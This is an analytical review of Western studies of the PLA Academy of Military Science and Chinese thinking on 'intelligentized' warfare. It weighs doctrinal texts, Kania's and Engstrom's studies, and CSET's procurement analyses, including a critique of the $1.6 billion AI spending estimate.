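# Western analyses of the PLA Academy of Military Science and intelligentized warfare

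## What outside analysts study and what sources they have

Intelligentized warfare is the kind of war that writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) expect once artificial intelligence is used throughout weapons, command and logistics. The PLA, the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, publishes little about what it owns or how it plans to fight. Since about 2017, mostly American researchers have tried to work out its thinking and its progress on military AI from Chinese military writing, published purchasing records and US government assessments. Much of the Chinese writing comes from the Academy of Military Science (AMS) in Beijing, so judging these studies requires knowing what the academy does and how far its texts reflect the PLA's views.

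### The Academy of Military Science

The academy dates from 1958 and originally worked on military "science" in the Marxist sense. It reports directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the PLA, and takes its assignments from it. Joel Wuthnow, a researcher at the US National Defense University, described its role in *China’s “New” Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, January 2019). The academy's basic job is to write what Western militaries call doctrine, the internal guidelines for using forces at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. Its scholars also draft China's defence white papers, edit the journal *China Military Science* and publish books through the academy's own press. The journal covers many subjects and carried 32 articles on civil-military integration between 2013 and 2018.

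Outside analysts closely read public articles by Academy researchers because those researchers work alongside the people who write the secret doctrine. Analysts go wrong when they infer from this that an article states doctrine.

In July 2017 Xi Jinping, who chairs the CMC, told the academy's staff to integrate military theory with science and technology. That year the academy took in six institutes from the PLA's former general departments, covering medicine, systems engineering, defence technology innovation, military law, chemical defence and defence engineering. Its older theoretical departments merged into a War Institute and a Military Political Work Institute. The CMC appointed Yang Xuejun, an engineer who had run the National University of Defense Technology, as president, and the academy hired 120 civilian researchers in the first year of the reform. Wuthnow says the reform came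 about because the people who drafted regulations had hardly any contact with the PLA's scientists.

Early accounts of the merger's results differed. In May 2018 *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, credited the academy with more than 3,300 research tasks under way and over 100 "high-end" reports. Wuthnow was more doubtful. His contacts at the academy suggested that scholars still worked mostly within their own communities, at scattered sites, and he found few examples of institutes cooperating. He proposed signs of cooperation that outsiders could look for, such as papers with co-authors from different institutes. His assessment relies on unnamed contacts and dates from eighteen months after the merger, so it is limited evidence about the academy in 2026. Since the merger, an "AMS author" may be a strategist in the War Institute or a chemist whose laboratory joined in 2017, and only the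 strategist's work is closely related to doctrine.

It is hard to establish who leads the academy in 2026. Public biographies still give Yang as president and Ling Huanxin, in post since June 2023, as political commissar, the party's officer alongside the commander, but such listings are weak evidence at the moment. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. They inferred the second group from absences at meetings that the officers should have attended. Of 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached three-star posts later, 41 are in one of these two groups. Yang and Ling are both full generals. Military academies are among the bodies affected, but the database stops at lieutenant general, so it doesn't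 cover the researchers who write the articles.

In August 2026 the Chinese Academy of Engineering dropped a former head of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission from its online roster without an announcement, according to Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026). The commission and the AMS are separate bodies under the CMC. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that the removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 28 August left the CMC with two active members, down from seven; one of the two is Xi. Lin and colleagues see little disruption so far to the PLA's routine work, and the AMS has presumably gone on writing. But most of the high command of 2019 has gone, so an AMS text from that year may not represent the current high command's view.

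### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA writers divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization (机械化) means equipping the force with powered and armoured machines such as tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatization (信息化), networks, sensors and data links decide the outcome of fighting. Intelligentization (智能化), which they say will follow, builds artificial intelligence into weapons, command and support.

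The terms entered official language at different times. At the 2002 party congress, Jiang Zemin described mechanization and informatization as a double task for the PLA. The 2004 defence white paper referred to local wars under informatized conditions, and by 2015 "informationized local wars" had become the standard phrase for the wars the PLA should be ready to win. Military intelligentization appeared in Xi's report to the October 2017 party congress, which also set 2020 as the date for basically completing mechanization. In CNAS's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* (2019), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, noted that the July 2019 defence white paper was the first in four years. The white paper's official English version describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In 2020 the party leadership called for all three processes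 to develop together, so the stages overlap in policy as well as in practice.

The awkward English word "intelligentized" closely follows the Chinese 智能化. 智能 means "intelligence" in the sense of a capable mind or machine, and the same two characters end the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The suffix 化 turns a noun into a process, as "-ization" does. "Intelligence warfare" would mislead because English-speaking soldiers use "intelligence" for information about the enemy, for which Chinese has a different word. "Intelligent warfare" reads better but loses both the sense of a process under way and the parallel to the two earlier stages.

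Kania calls "intelligentization" hard to define exactly. Wuthnow's working definition is broad, covering robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and big data as well as AI. A PLA author can therefore report progress in "intelligentization" that involves no machine learning, and a Western study that counts mentions of the word may include such reports.

### Which sources carry weight

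An authoritative text is one whose issuing body gives it standing as PLA policy or doctrine, as opposed to one author's opinion. Analysts differ over details, but a workable ranking runs from the top down like this:

1. The military strategic guidelines, which serve as China's military strategy, and the operational doctrine beneath them. The CMC has not published the guidelines in recent years, and most doctrine is secret too.
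2. Party congress reports and defence white papers. They commit the leadership, but they give military AI a line or two, and the white papers address foreign readers as well as Chinese ones.
3. Textbooks from the AMS and from China's National Defense University (NDU), which trains senior commanders.
4. Articles in military journals, including *China Military Science*. Most are proposals or arguments by individuals.
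5. Commentary in *PLA Daily*. The paper is official, though a column in it may be one officer's idea.
6. Company advertising. A brochure for a swarm controller is evidence that someone hopes to sell one.

Less authoritative sources tend to give more detail. Party reports don't explain why a missile brigade's data links fail. In May 2025, *PLA Daily* ran seven articles on data in warfare, which Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) summarized in English in *PLA Watch #5*. The articles described problems including incompatible hardware and software, data locked in separate systems, and commanders who still relied on intuition. Officers' complaints about their own service are often better evidence of its condition than a white paper is, but they are a much weaker source on its strategy.

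Because the top tier is closed, analysts try to reconstruct it from the tiers below. Wuthnow and the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel did this for the strategy the PLA adopted in 2019. Any set of guidelines has six components, each with its own fixed vocabulary, so they searched available sources, including work by AMS experts, for changes in that vocabulary after January 2019. Apart from the strategy's name, they found no changes in wording consistent with a major change in strategy. By their count, all nine earlier strategies, from 1949 to 2014, had made at least minor substantive changes. The method is careful, but it can only detect changes that appear in open sources.

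### The Science of Military Strategy

The publisher of the textbook *Science of Military Strategy* matters because two institutions issue books under that title. The AMS published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The NDU published its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and August 2020. Wuthnow reviewed the newest version in May 2021 in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*. He classes the series as teaching material rather than doctrine, although its authors probably had access to the unpublished guidelines and based some judgements on them.

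Analysts have usually rated the 2013 book closer to official thinking than the 2020 book because it came from the AMS, which writes doctrine. The 2020 book came from the NDU, a school, and is a guide to what senior officers learn there. It is also seven years newer, which matters a good deal on a subject like AI. PLA contacts told Wuthnow that the NDU might now take strategy and the AMS the lower levels of war, so the AMS may never replace its edition.

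The 2013 book contains almost nothing on AI, robotics or big data, while the 2020 book covers intelligentization in chapter after chapter. Some of that difference reflects a change in PLA thinking, and some may only reflect a change of authors. Wuthnow's comparison of the NDU's own 2017 and 2020 versions is cleaner. The same general led both drafting teams, the structure is almost identical, and the 2020 version is only ten pages longer, so new wording is more likely to be deliberate.

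The 2017 edition already referred to intelligentization. The 2020 revision added more references, including a passage stating that the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent". Most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. Wuthnow concluded that the book offers new detail without fundamentally rethinking strategy. The new detail describes what the services should build and doesn't show that any unit has built it.

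The 2020 textbook also states that the basic form of operations has moved from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations". Wuthnow and Fravel searched more widely and found no major change in strategy. The new phrase alone could suggest one, because the basic form of operations is one of the judgements on which the guidelines rest. Analysts who find a new phrase in a textbook therefore have reason to check it against other sources.

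### What reaches readers in English

Few people who cite these books can read them in Chinese, and two American programmes provide many of the English translations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translates mainly documents on technology, including plans, regulations, funding notices and some military writing. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, translates whole military textbooks, including both the 2013 and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*. Readers who don't know Chinese can now check a quotation against its chapter, which they could not do when the first studies of PLA thinking on AI came out.

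Both programmes have to choose what to translate, and a centre for emerging technology will naturally choose texts about emerging technology. Someone who knows the PLA only through such texts will probably overestimate how much of its writing is about AI rather than logistics, training or party discipline. Books are also easier to select than the many journal articles in which PLA authors disagree with one another, so a doctrine can look more settled in English than in Chinese. A reader who has only the two translated editions can compare only 2013 with 2020, which is misleading.

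Inconsistent translation can also mislead readers. In the same May 2025 issue, Morris and colleagues reprinted four abstracts from a Chinese conference on command and control. Three concern the war in Ukraine, and none comes from the AMS. Two list the authors' university as the "National University of Science and Technology", and a third lists it as the "National University of Defense Technology". The Chinese name is identical in all three. A reader who saw only the English would count two universities and might take one of them for a civilian school.

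Access to original Chinese sources has narrowed. In April 2023 CNKI, the main commercial database of Chinese academic work, cut off foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Around the same time, users abroad reported trouble reaching company registers and some procurement notices. China revised its Counter-Espionage Law that year, and in May 2025 the government and the CMC issued rules to protect military-industry sites, including those of private firms, against espionage and leaks. The rules cover facilities, not documents, but they give suppliers another reason to keep military contracts off their websites.

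Although access has narrowed, outside analysts could still read *PLA Daily* and at least some conference abstracts in 2025, and CSET researchers based a study published that year on contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. Checking such evidence has become harder. If a notice has since gone offline, the analyst's saved copy may be the only one a foreign reader can consult, and a gap in recent records may mean either that the PLA bought less or that it published less.

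### The main studies by date

- 2017: Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, on Chinese military writing about AI.
- 2018: RAND's study of system destruction warfare, the PLA theory of paralysing an enemy's networks.
- 2019: Wuthnow's article in China Brief on the reorganized AMS.
- 2021: Wuthnow's comparison in China Brief of the 2017 and 2020 strategy textbooks.
- 2021: CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, on PLA purchases of AI.
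- 2025: CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, on AI-related contract awards.
- Yearly since 2000: the Pentagon's report to Congress on China's military.

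## Judging conclusions drawn from Chinese military writing

In November 2017, a month after military intelligentization appeared in Xi's report to the party congress, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington published *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of the PLA's views on AI (Kania, 2017). Kania drew on Chinese press reports, government plans, scholarly articles, technical papers and patents, and on conversations with PLA academics. She called the analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative" and meant it as a baseline for later work. The evidence for its claims varies greatly in strength, and readers can use the endnotes to check how well a claim is supported.

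### Five uses, a board game and a leap

Kania sorted the PLA's projects into five areas, roughly from those likely to produce results soon to those further off:

1. Unmanned vehicles and missiles with some autonomy. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence firm, showed a swarm of 67 small drones in November 2016 and one of 119 in June 2017.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis. The speech-recognition company iFlytek was apparently working with the PLA on a voice module.
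3. Information warfare. A CETC institute held a patent on detecting network intrusions with deep neural networks.
4. War-gaming, simulation and training. In September 2017 the program CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat human teams by 7 to 1 at a national war-gaming final.
5. Support for commanders' decisions. By December 2015 a team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defense Technology had reportedly supplied some units with a new command system.

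These examples are better evidence of activity than of capability. Kania knew of Liu's system from Chinese press profiles that praised him. Contract notices are a firmer check on such claims. She wrote that she could not judge how advanced the reported systems were without more technical detail. Kania (2020) later looked for signs of progress in the weapons themselves and still found their sophistication difficult to evaluate.

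She was most struck by the PLA's interest in using AI for command, and much of her evidence for it concerns the PLA's response to a Go match. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. By early April the AMS journal *China Military Science* had published a summary of a workshop on the match, with participants from the AMS, the NDU and the National University of Defense Technology. In August the CMC's Joint Staff Department wrote in the party journal *Seeking Truth* that the match demonstrated AI's "tremendous potential" in command, planning and decision support. Because a CMC department published that article under its own name, it is good evidence that the interest reached the top. PLA researchers also saw limits to the comparison with Go, pointing out that a commander rarely has good data on the opponent and that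 an algorithm needs a great deal of it.

Kania's boldest forecast was that the PLA would try to leap ahead of the United States instead of following the same path a few years behind. The PLA had largely missed the military revolution that came with information technology, and its writers feared a second "generational gap". They saw AI as a field where the United States had no settled lead. Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, who used the phrase 弯道超车 ("overtaking on a bend"). His post gave his words weight, but he also had a stake in the claim because his commission existed to promote new military technology.

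### One author behind the singularity

The "singularity" of the title is a point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow. Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", but her endnotes for it all refer to a single article by Chen Hanghui. The website China Military Online published the article on 18 March 2016, three days after the AlphaGo match ended. Kania gives Chen's affiliation, the Nanjing Army Command College, but no rank. The article is also her source for the predictions that AI will speed up operations until humans can only supervise, and that machines will become the main fighters while people plan and command.

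The idea that the report is named after comes from a teacher or researcher at an army college, writing for a news site, not from the AMS. The underlying worry about speed has better support, because Kania also cites a July 2016 article in *China Military Science* by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya on the challenges that intelligentization poses for command. Still, one journal article and one website article fall well short of being doctrine.

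### Would the PLA take humans out of decisions?

Kania argued that the PLA might be readier than the US military to let machines decide without a human "in the loop", that is, without a person approving each action. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. AI speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. At some point a human who must approve each step slows down his own side.
2. PLA writers discuss that prospect openly, while US officials had promised to keep humans in charge of lethal force.
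3. PLA writers had published little about legal or ethical limits, and the PLA has tended to use international law as a weapon, which it calls "legal warfare".
4. Senior PLA officers distrust their subordinates. They often reach past intermediate headquarters to direct small units themselves, and the force has trouble finding skilled people. A machine might look more reliable.
5. The PLA could therefore be less averse to full automation than the United States is.

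Kania raised most of the objections herself, many of them in footnotes. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI. Several AMS texts alluded to intelligentization, but she saw no coherent or agreed theory in them or anywhere else in the PLA. She thought a consensus on removing humans was unlikely, and she did not expect an early move to full autonomy. Liu Guozhi, the most senior figure she cited, called a hybrid of human and machine intelligence the highest form of future intelligence.

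The point about command culture is the weakest part of the argument because it supports either conclusion. A general who won't trust a colonel with a decision may hand it to a machine, or he may trust the machine even less. Kania acknowledges both possibilities and notes that the CMC keeps direct control of the forces it considers strategic. She also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who predicted that authoritarian regimes would drift towards total automation, but that is an American's opinion and adds nothing to the Chinese evidence.

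### What larger samples found

Later researchers worked from defined sets of articles, which lets readers tell a common view from a rare one. CSET published *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* in 2020. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) used newspapers and other official media in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organization CNA. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) returned to the journals to look for doubts.

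| Study | Articles | Dates | Who wrote or published them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 from journals | 2016–2020 | PLA officers, defence engineers, academics |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 from six media outlets | October 2017–December 2020 | Party, state and military media; three-quarters from PLA-affiliated publishers |
| Bresnick | 59, chosen from 130 journal articles | 2020–2022 | 20 by PLA affiliates, 16 by defence-industry staff, 12 by academics outside the PLA, 11 other or unknown |

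Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that most writers expected people to stay in command, above all at the strategic level, with looser control over machines in tactical fighting. These writers argued that people design the weapons, that war aims to influence a human enemy, and that machines lack creativity. A minority expected machines to replace humans completely because future war would be too fast and complex. Chen's 2016 forecast that machines would fight while people supervised and commanded is closer to the majority view, although it starts from the minority's worry about speed. The majority view should be read with some caution because many of the articles echo the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars, and a writer in *PLA Daily* has good reason to repeat it whatever he thinks of autonomous weapons.

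The claim that PLA writers neglect ethics is out of date. Kania noticed their silence on the subject in 2017, probably because the literature was still new. By 2020 they were discussing machines that kill civilians, soldiers who grow numb to killing, and who should answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes. Bresnick found similar worries about escalation, friendly fire and loss of control. These discussions don't bind the PLA, and China's official position at the United Nations favours only limited restrictions on autonomous weapons.

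Pollpeter and Kerrigan also found no articles proposing AI as a remedy for the failings that the PLA calls the "five incapables", which include officers' inability to judge a situation or make operational decisions. This is weak evidence against Kania's suggestion that the PLA might use AI to work around its own people, because military newspapers are an unlikely place to suggest replacing incompetent officers with software.

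The Chinese authors Bresnick reviewed had more practical complaints. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it lacks combat data for training its systems, and exercises are a poor substitute. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. Others complained of weak sensors, fragile communications, missing technical standards and poor testing. They also doubted that commanders would trust recommendations that no one could explain. Most thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University wrote that "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy", meaning AI rather than espionage, though Bresnick thought this was an overstatement.

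The sample favours articles about danger because the search paired terms for AI with "weapon", "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability". Bresnick then concentrated on the 59 articles that discussed obstacles, so the study describes Chinese experts' doubts but can't show what share of the experts hold them. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, reasonably, because open criticism of the PLA can harm a career. But a recommendation doesn't necessarily indicate a weakness, since engineers everywhere recommend better sensors even when they already have good ones.

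The National University of Defense Technology is the most frequent affiliation in the set, and the AMS is not among the top seven. Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence the PLA, and says that even those inside it may not know its latest systems. The articles are good evidence of what technical people find difficult but poor evidence of what commanders have decided.

### A theory older than the turn to AI

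In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND, an American research organization, studied writing with much higher standing to explain how the PLA thinks modern wars are won. US Pacific Command paid for the work.

PLA authors watched the US-led victories over Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999 and concluded that an army can lose without being wiped out. They describe modern war as systems confrontation, a contest between "operational systems" made up of networked weapons, sensors, headquarters and supply. Their theory of victory, system destruction warfare, holds that one side wins by paralysing the other's network so that its surviving forces can no longer work together.

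Engstrom found four types of target in this literature. Suppose the enemy system is an air-defence network with two radars, a command post and four missile batteries:

1. The flow of information. Jamming the link between the radars and the command post leaves all the equipment intact but gives the batteries nothing to shoot at.
2. The essential elements, meaning capabilities such as reconnaissance, command and firepower. Enough decoys on the radar screens take away the network's ability to find real aircraft.
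3. The operational architecture, meaning the physical nodes behind those capabilities. Missiles destroy the radars, the command post and the batteries themselves, which takes many accurate strikes.
4. Time sequence and tempo. A strike destroys one battery just before it receives its order to fire. The command post has to notice the loss, choose another battery and start again, while the aircraft fly on.

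Most sources list five components in the PLA's own operational system: command, firepower strike, information confrontation, reconnaissance intelligence, and support. Some authors combine firepower with information confrontation and count four, while others split firepower and count as many as seven. The functions hardly change, so the disagreement is mostly about labels. Commanders assemble such a system for a particular campaign, and most of it doesn't exist in peacetime.

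Ten works in Engstrom's reference list come from Military Science Press, the academy's publisher. They date from 1997 to 2014 and include two editions of the PLA's dictionary of military terms and the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy*. His newest Chinese sources are from 2015. A press also publishes authors from outside its parent body, so these books do not all represent the academy's view. Still, textbooks, dictionaries and the 2015 defence white paper all use the idea of system against system, so the general theory is about as well supported as open sources allow. The details are less well supported, since most of the account of the four target types comes from one 2012 textbook on joint campaigns.

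The study also provides limited evidence about AI, because all these sources predate AlphaGo and Xi's 2017 speech, and the theory does not require machine learning. An analyst who cites Engstrom to show that the PLA plans AI attacks on enemy networks needs other evidence for the use of AI.

### Refinement or leap

Engstrom acknowledged several limits to his analysis. He could read only public writing, from which the PLA may withhold important advances. Many of the systems described in the textbooks were aspirations. For example, China did not yet have satellites to give early warning of missile launches. PLA authors also still disagreed over how to build an operational system.

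He nevertheless expected the PLA to refine its existing framework in the near term, since its thinkers had until then added new functions without starting again. The PLA also admitted that it had not finished mechanizing, and he thought this might make it wary of risky leaps. Kania had forecast the opposite a few months earlier.

Texts published since then mostly support Engstrom. Wuthnow and Fravel found no major change in the 2019 strategy. Writers in Bresnick's sample treat AI as a way to connect sensors, weapons and headquarters, which systems confrontation already required. The search for weak points in a network, also part of systems confrontation, reappears in what the Pentagon calls Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. The hope of a leap has survived as a theme. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Bassler and Noon (2021) found Chinese theorists still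 writing of "leapfrog development", though the PLA had adopted neither a definition of intelligentization nor a formal plan for it.

This evidence concerns ideas, and equipment can improve very quickly even while the theory for using it stays old. Part of Engstrom's reasoning is also weaker now that the 2020 target date for basic mechanization has passed.

### When one author becomes "the PLA"

Chen's article is an example of how one man's prediction can be attributed to a wider group. The prediction became the view of "certain PLA thinkers" and then the title of a report on the PLA. Kania warned in a footnote that by "the PLA" she did not mean a leadership with one opinion, but readers who stop at the summary will miss it. Ahmad (2025), in a working paper on intelligentization, similarly reports what people argue "in Chinese military circles" and then moves on to what the Chinese military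 seems to be doing. The wording doesn't show how many people made the argument or whom they worked for.

Two Western studies that agree may be quoting the same person. Kania and Bresnick, writing seven years apart, both cite remarks Liu Guozhi made in 2017 about "overtaking at a bend". Readers can check for this by following the endnotes, counting the separate authors, noting their employers and ranks, and seeing whether a higher body later took up the idea. Claims about Chinese military interest in AlphaGo hold up well under this check, but claims about the singularity do not.

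### Borrowed ideas

Circularity is harder to spot. PLA writers read American military documents closely, so a Western analyst reading their work may mistake an American idea for a Chinese one.

According to Kania, PLA researchers followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy of the mid-2010s that relied on AI and robotics to keep the US military ahead. They also took the distinction between humans "in the loop" and "on the loop" from American writing. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the NDU lectured on Deep Green, an American research programme of the 2000s that tried to predict the course of a battle and suggest options to the commander. Kania inferred that PLA researchers might build something comparable. They might, but militaries routinely study their rivals' programmes. She also noted that her five areas of use matched American priorities fairly closely. This could be because both militaries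 had the same needs, or because one had been reading the other's plans.

The borrowing also adds to alarm on both sides. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, found Chinese military authors citing the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as evidence that Washington wanted to dominate the field. In 2021 the same commission warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections, and compared their fears to the "missile gap" of the Cold War. Chinese authors who write that the United States is ahead may therefore be repeating American publicity, and their belief, though real, is a poor measure of the actual gap.

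Statements about the PLA's own troubles are much less prone to this problem, because the Dalian authors could not have learned about their own paper records from an American document. The *PLA Daily* series of May 2025 that Morris and colleagues summarized is valuable for the same reason. Its complaints about data locked in separate systems repeat what engineers and academics had written in specialist journals between 2020 and 2022. The newspaper, which has a different audience, was still printing those complaints three years later.

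## Judging conclusions drawn from purchasing records

Articles by PLA officers show what the officers think about AI, but not whether anyone has paid for it. Procurement notices are better evidence of that. PLA units and defence firms publish them to find suppliers and to announce whom they have chosen. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), the best-known study of these notices, used records from 2020 to find out which AI systems the PLA was buying, from whom and for roughly how much.

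### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

The CSET researchers narrowed the records down in four steps:

1. They collected 66,207 notices published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. These included statements of requirements, price inquiries, invitations to bid, awards and cancellations.
2. They found 21,086 notices that announced equipment contracts and kept 18,354 public ones. For notices marked "confidential" or "secret" they had little more than a title.
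3. They searched the contract names for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm", "automatic" and "learning". This produced 523 matches.
4. They read the matches and dropped 180 with no clear link to AI, such as automatic drilling equipment. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

"PLA contracts" is a loose name for this set, because the PLA's service branches awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 contracts. State-owned defence companies, theatre commands and research bodies under the CMC awarded the other 14,628. The biggest buyer of AI-related equipment was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and missiles, with 82 contracts. A sensor purchase by CASC is evidence about CASC's work, and the PLA may never receive the product. AI-related contracts made up 5 percent of the service branches' awards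 but only about 1 percent of the other buyers' awards, so the 1.9 percent average depends heavily on how many company purchases are in the sample.

Fedasiuk and colleagues also defined AI broadly, counting off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution. They acknowledged that they often could not tell a remotely piloted aircraft from an autonomous one. Their examples of AI-related electronic warfare include an automatic switch for fibre-optic lines and a "smart pressurizer". The 343 contracts are for products described as smart, unmanned or automatic, and the number that involve machine learning could be much smaller.

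A keyword search can also miss contracts with plain titles. To test for this, the researchers gave their labelled examples to Elicit, a research tool built on the language model GPT-3, and used it to review 1,000 records from the original dataset. Elicit flagged a few more contracts, but none concerned AI.

### What the contracts were for

The researchers sorted the 343 contracts by use. They gave no figure for "other", which here is the remainder.

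| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other | 41 | 12% |

CSET also used Elicit to check these labels, and its output matched only 50 percent of them. One of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements, changed some labels and ran Elicit again, which raised agreement to 62 percent. CSET kept the human label where the two still differed. Elicit used GPT-3, a weak model by later standards, so many of the errors may have been Elicit's. But the second score is not independent confirmation, because the researcher had seen Elicit's answers before changing the labels. CSET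 gave no agreement rate for two people coding separately, which would have been a better test. The gap between 121 vehicle contracts and 15 command contracts is probably real, but the order of the smaller categories could easily change with another coder.

The AMS awarded 34 of the contracts, more than three times as many as the Air Force. In August 2020, for example, it chose Hunan Gaozhi Technology to supply "intelligent satellite simulation software". Fedasiuk and colleagues discuss this purchase under vehicles, though it would fit equally well under simulation. Because the academy now includes technical institutes, its purchases are better evidence of laboratory work than of new doctrine.

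The records seem to conflict most with Chinese military writing on command and control. Kania had been most struck by the PLA's interest in AI for command, yet only 15 contracts concerned it. In one, the Ground Force ordered a "battalion and company command decision-making model" with software for human-machine teaming from the AI company 4Paradigm. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought that the most important command projects were probably classified, which would explain the low count. They supplemented the contracts with company advertisements for decision-support products, but could not confirm that the PLA had bought all of them. The low count is therefore only weak evidence against Kania's assessment, and the advertisements add only weak support.

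The report's conclusion wrongly describes contracts for information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum as "a plurality", meaning the largest group. The researchers counted 29 of them, fewer than for vehicles, surveillance or maintenance. The error matters because the conclusion uses these purchases to link PLA buying to system destruction warfare. Few contracts, too, support the forecast that the PLA will use AI to erode the American undersea advantage. Five were for autonomous underwater vehicles, and a handful of others concerned sonar, seabed mapping and target recognition.

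### The $1.6 billion estimate

The study's most quotable figure is that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. Fedasiuk and colleagues calculated it like this:

1. In 2017, the last year with a published breakdown, China spent 41 percent of its official defence budget on equipment.
2. The same share of the 2021 budget of $209 billion comes to about $86 billion.
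3. AI-related contracts were 1.9 percent of the public awards in the sample.
4. 1.9 percent of $86 billion is about $1.6 billion.

The last step treats a share of contracts as a share of money. Suppose a navy signs two contracts, one for a $60 million aircraft and one for a $240,000 algorithm. Half of its contracts are for AI, but AI accounts for only 0.4 percent of its spending. To calculate AI's share of spending, the researchers would have needed prices for the other 18,000 or so awards, and they published no total value for those.

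CSET had prices for 205 of the 343 AI-related contracts. They ranged from $1,300 for an alarm to $3 million for a drone data platform and totaled about $49 million. An endnote gives the same sum as 3.5 billion yuan, which is about ten times too high. If the other 138 contracts cost the same on average, the total was about $82 million for the eight months, or $123 million over a full year. This report, not CSET, calculated those last two figures.

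The two annual figures differ by a factor of 13, and neither measures the PLA's actual spending. The $123 million figure excludes classified contracts, unannounced purchases and research inside the PLA's own institutes. It also includes parts bought by defence firms, and may count those parts again in the price of a finished drone. The $1.6 billion figure is correct only if AI contracts cost as much as the average equipment contract and the classified part of the budget has the same share of AI as the rest. The same method would give $4.3 billion if it used the service branches' 5 percent instead.

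Fedasiuk and colleagues called their estimate a floor because research funding and the most expensive projects probably fell outside the sample. Those omissions make the estimate too low, but the last step of the calculation makes it too high if AI contracts are cheaper than contracts for ships and aircraft, as their small size suggests. The published data don't show which error is larger, so the estimate can't be called a floor.

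The researchers paired their $1.6 billion estimate with an older CSET figure of $2.7 billion and concluded that Chinese spending was probably on a par with American spending. The two figures don't form a range, because the first covers equipment and the second was an upper limit on defence-related AI research in 2018. CSET later summarized its report, in a notice of coverage by the *South China Morning Post*, as showing that China's military "could be investing more" in AI than the United States.

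### Military-civil fusion in practice

Procurement records are much better evidence about suppliers, because an award notice usually names one. They offer a partial test of military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and resources between civilian and military organizations. If the policy works, companies from outside the old defence industry should be winning contracts.

In the 2020 sample, 331 notices named 273 different suppliers. Fedasiuk and colleagues classed 166 of these as private companies, most of them with fewer than 50 employees, and found that 108 had started since 2010. They wrote that the private companies received 61 percent of the AI contracts. But that figure appears to be the private share of suppliers, since 166 is 61 percent of 273 and their chart gives that share as 60.8 percent. They gave no separate figure for contracts.

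In a newer CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), the leading type of supplier depends on whether contracts are measured by number or by value. The study used keywords and a language model to select 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, then looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 (72 percent) were "nontraditional vendors", the study's term for companies that did not report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But state-owned firms took $242.9 million of the published contract value, against $100.8 million for the nontraditional vendors. State-owned firms' contracts averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for nontraditional vendors.

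Newer companies were therefore winning many small contracts while established firms kept most of the money. McFaul and colleagues said the role of military-civil fusion policy in this was unclear. The label "nontraditional" also fits some of the newer companies only loosely. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when ownership passed to a group that included iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution.

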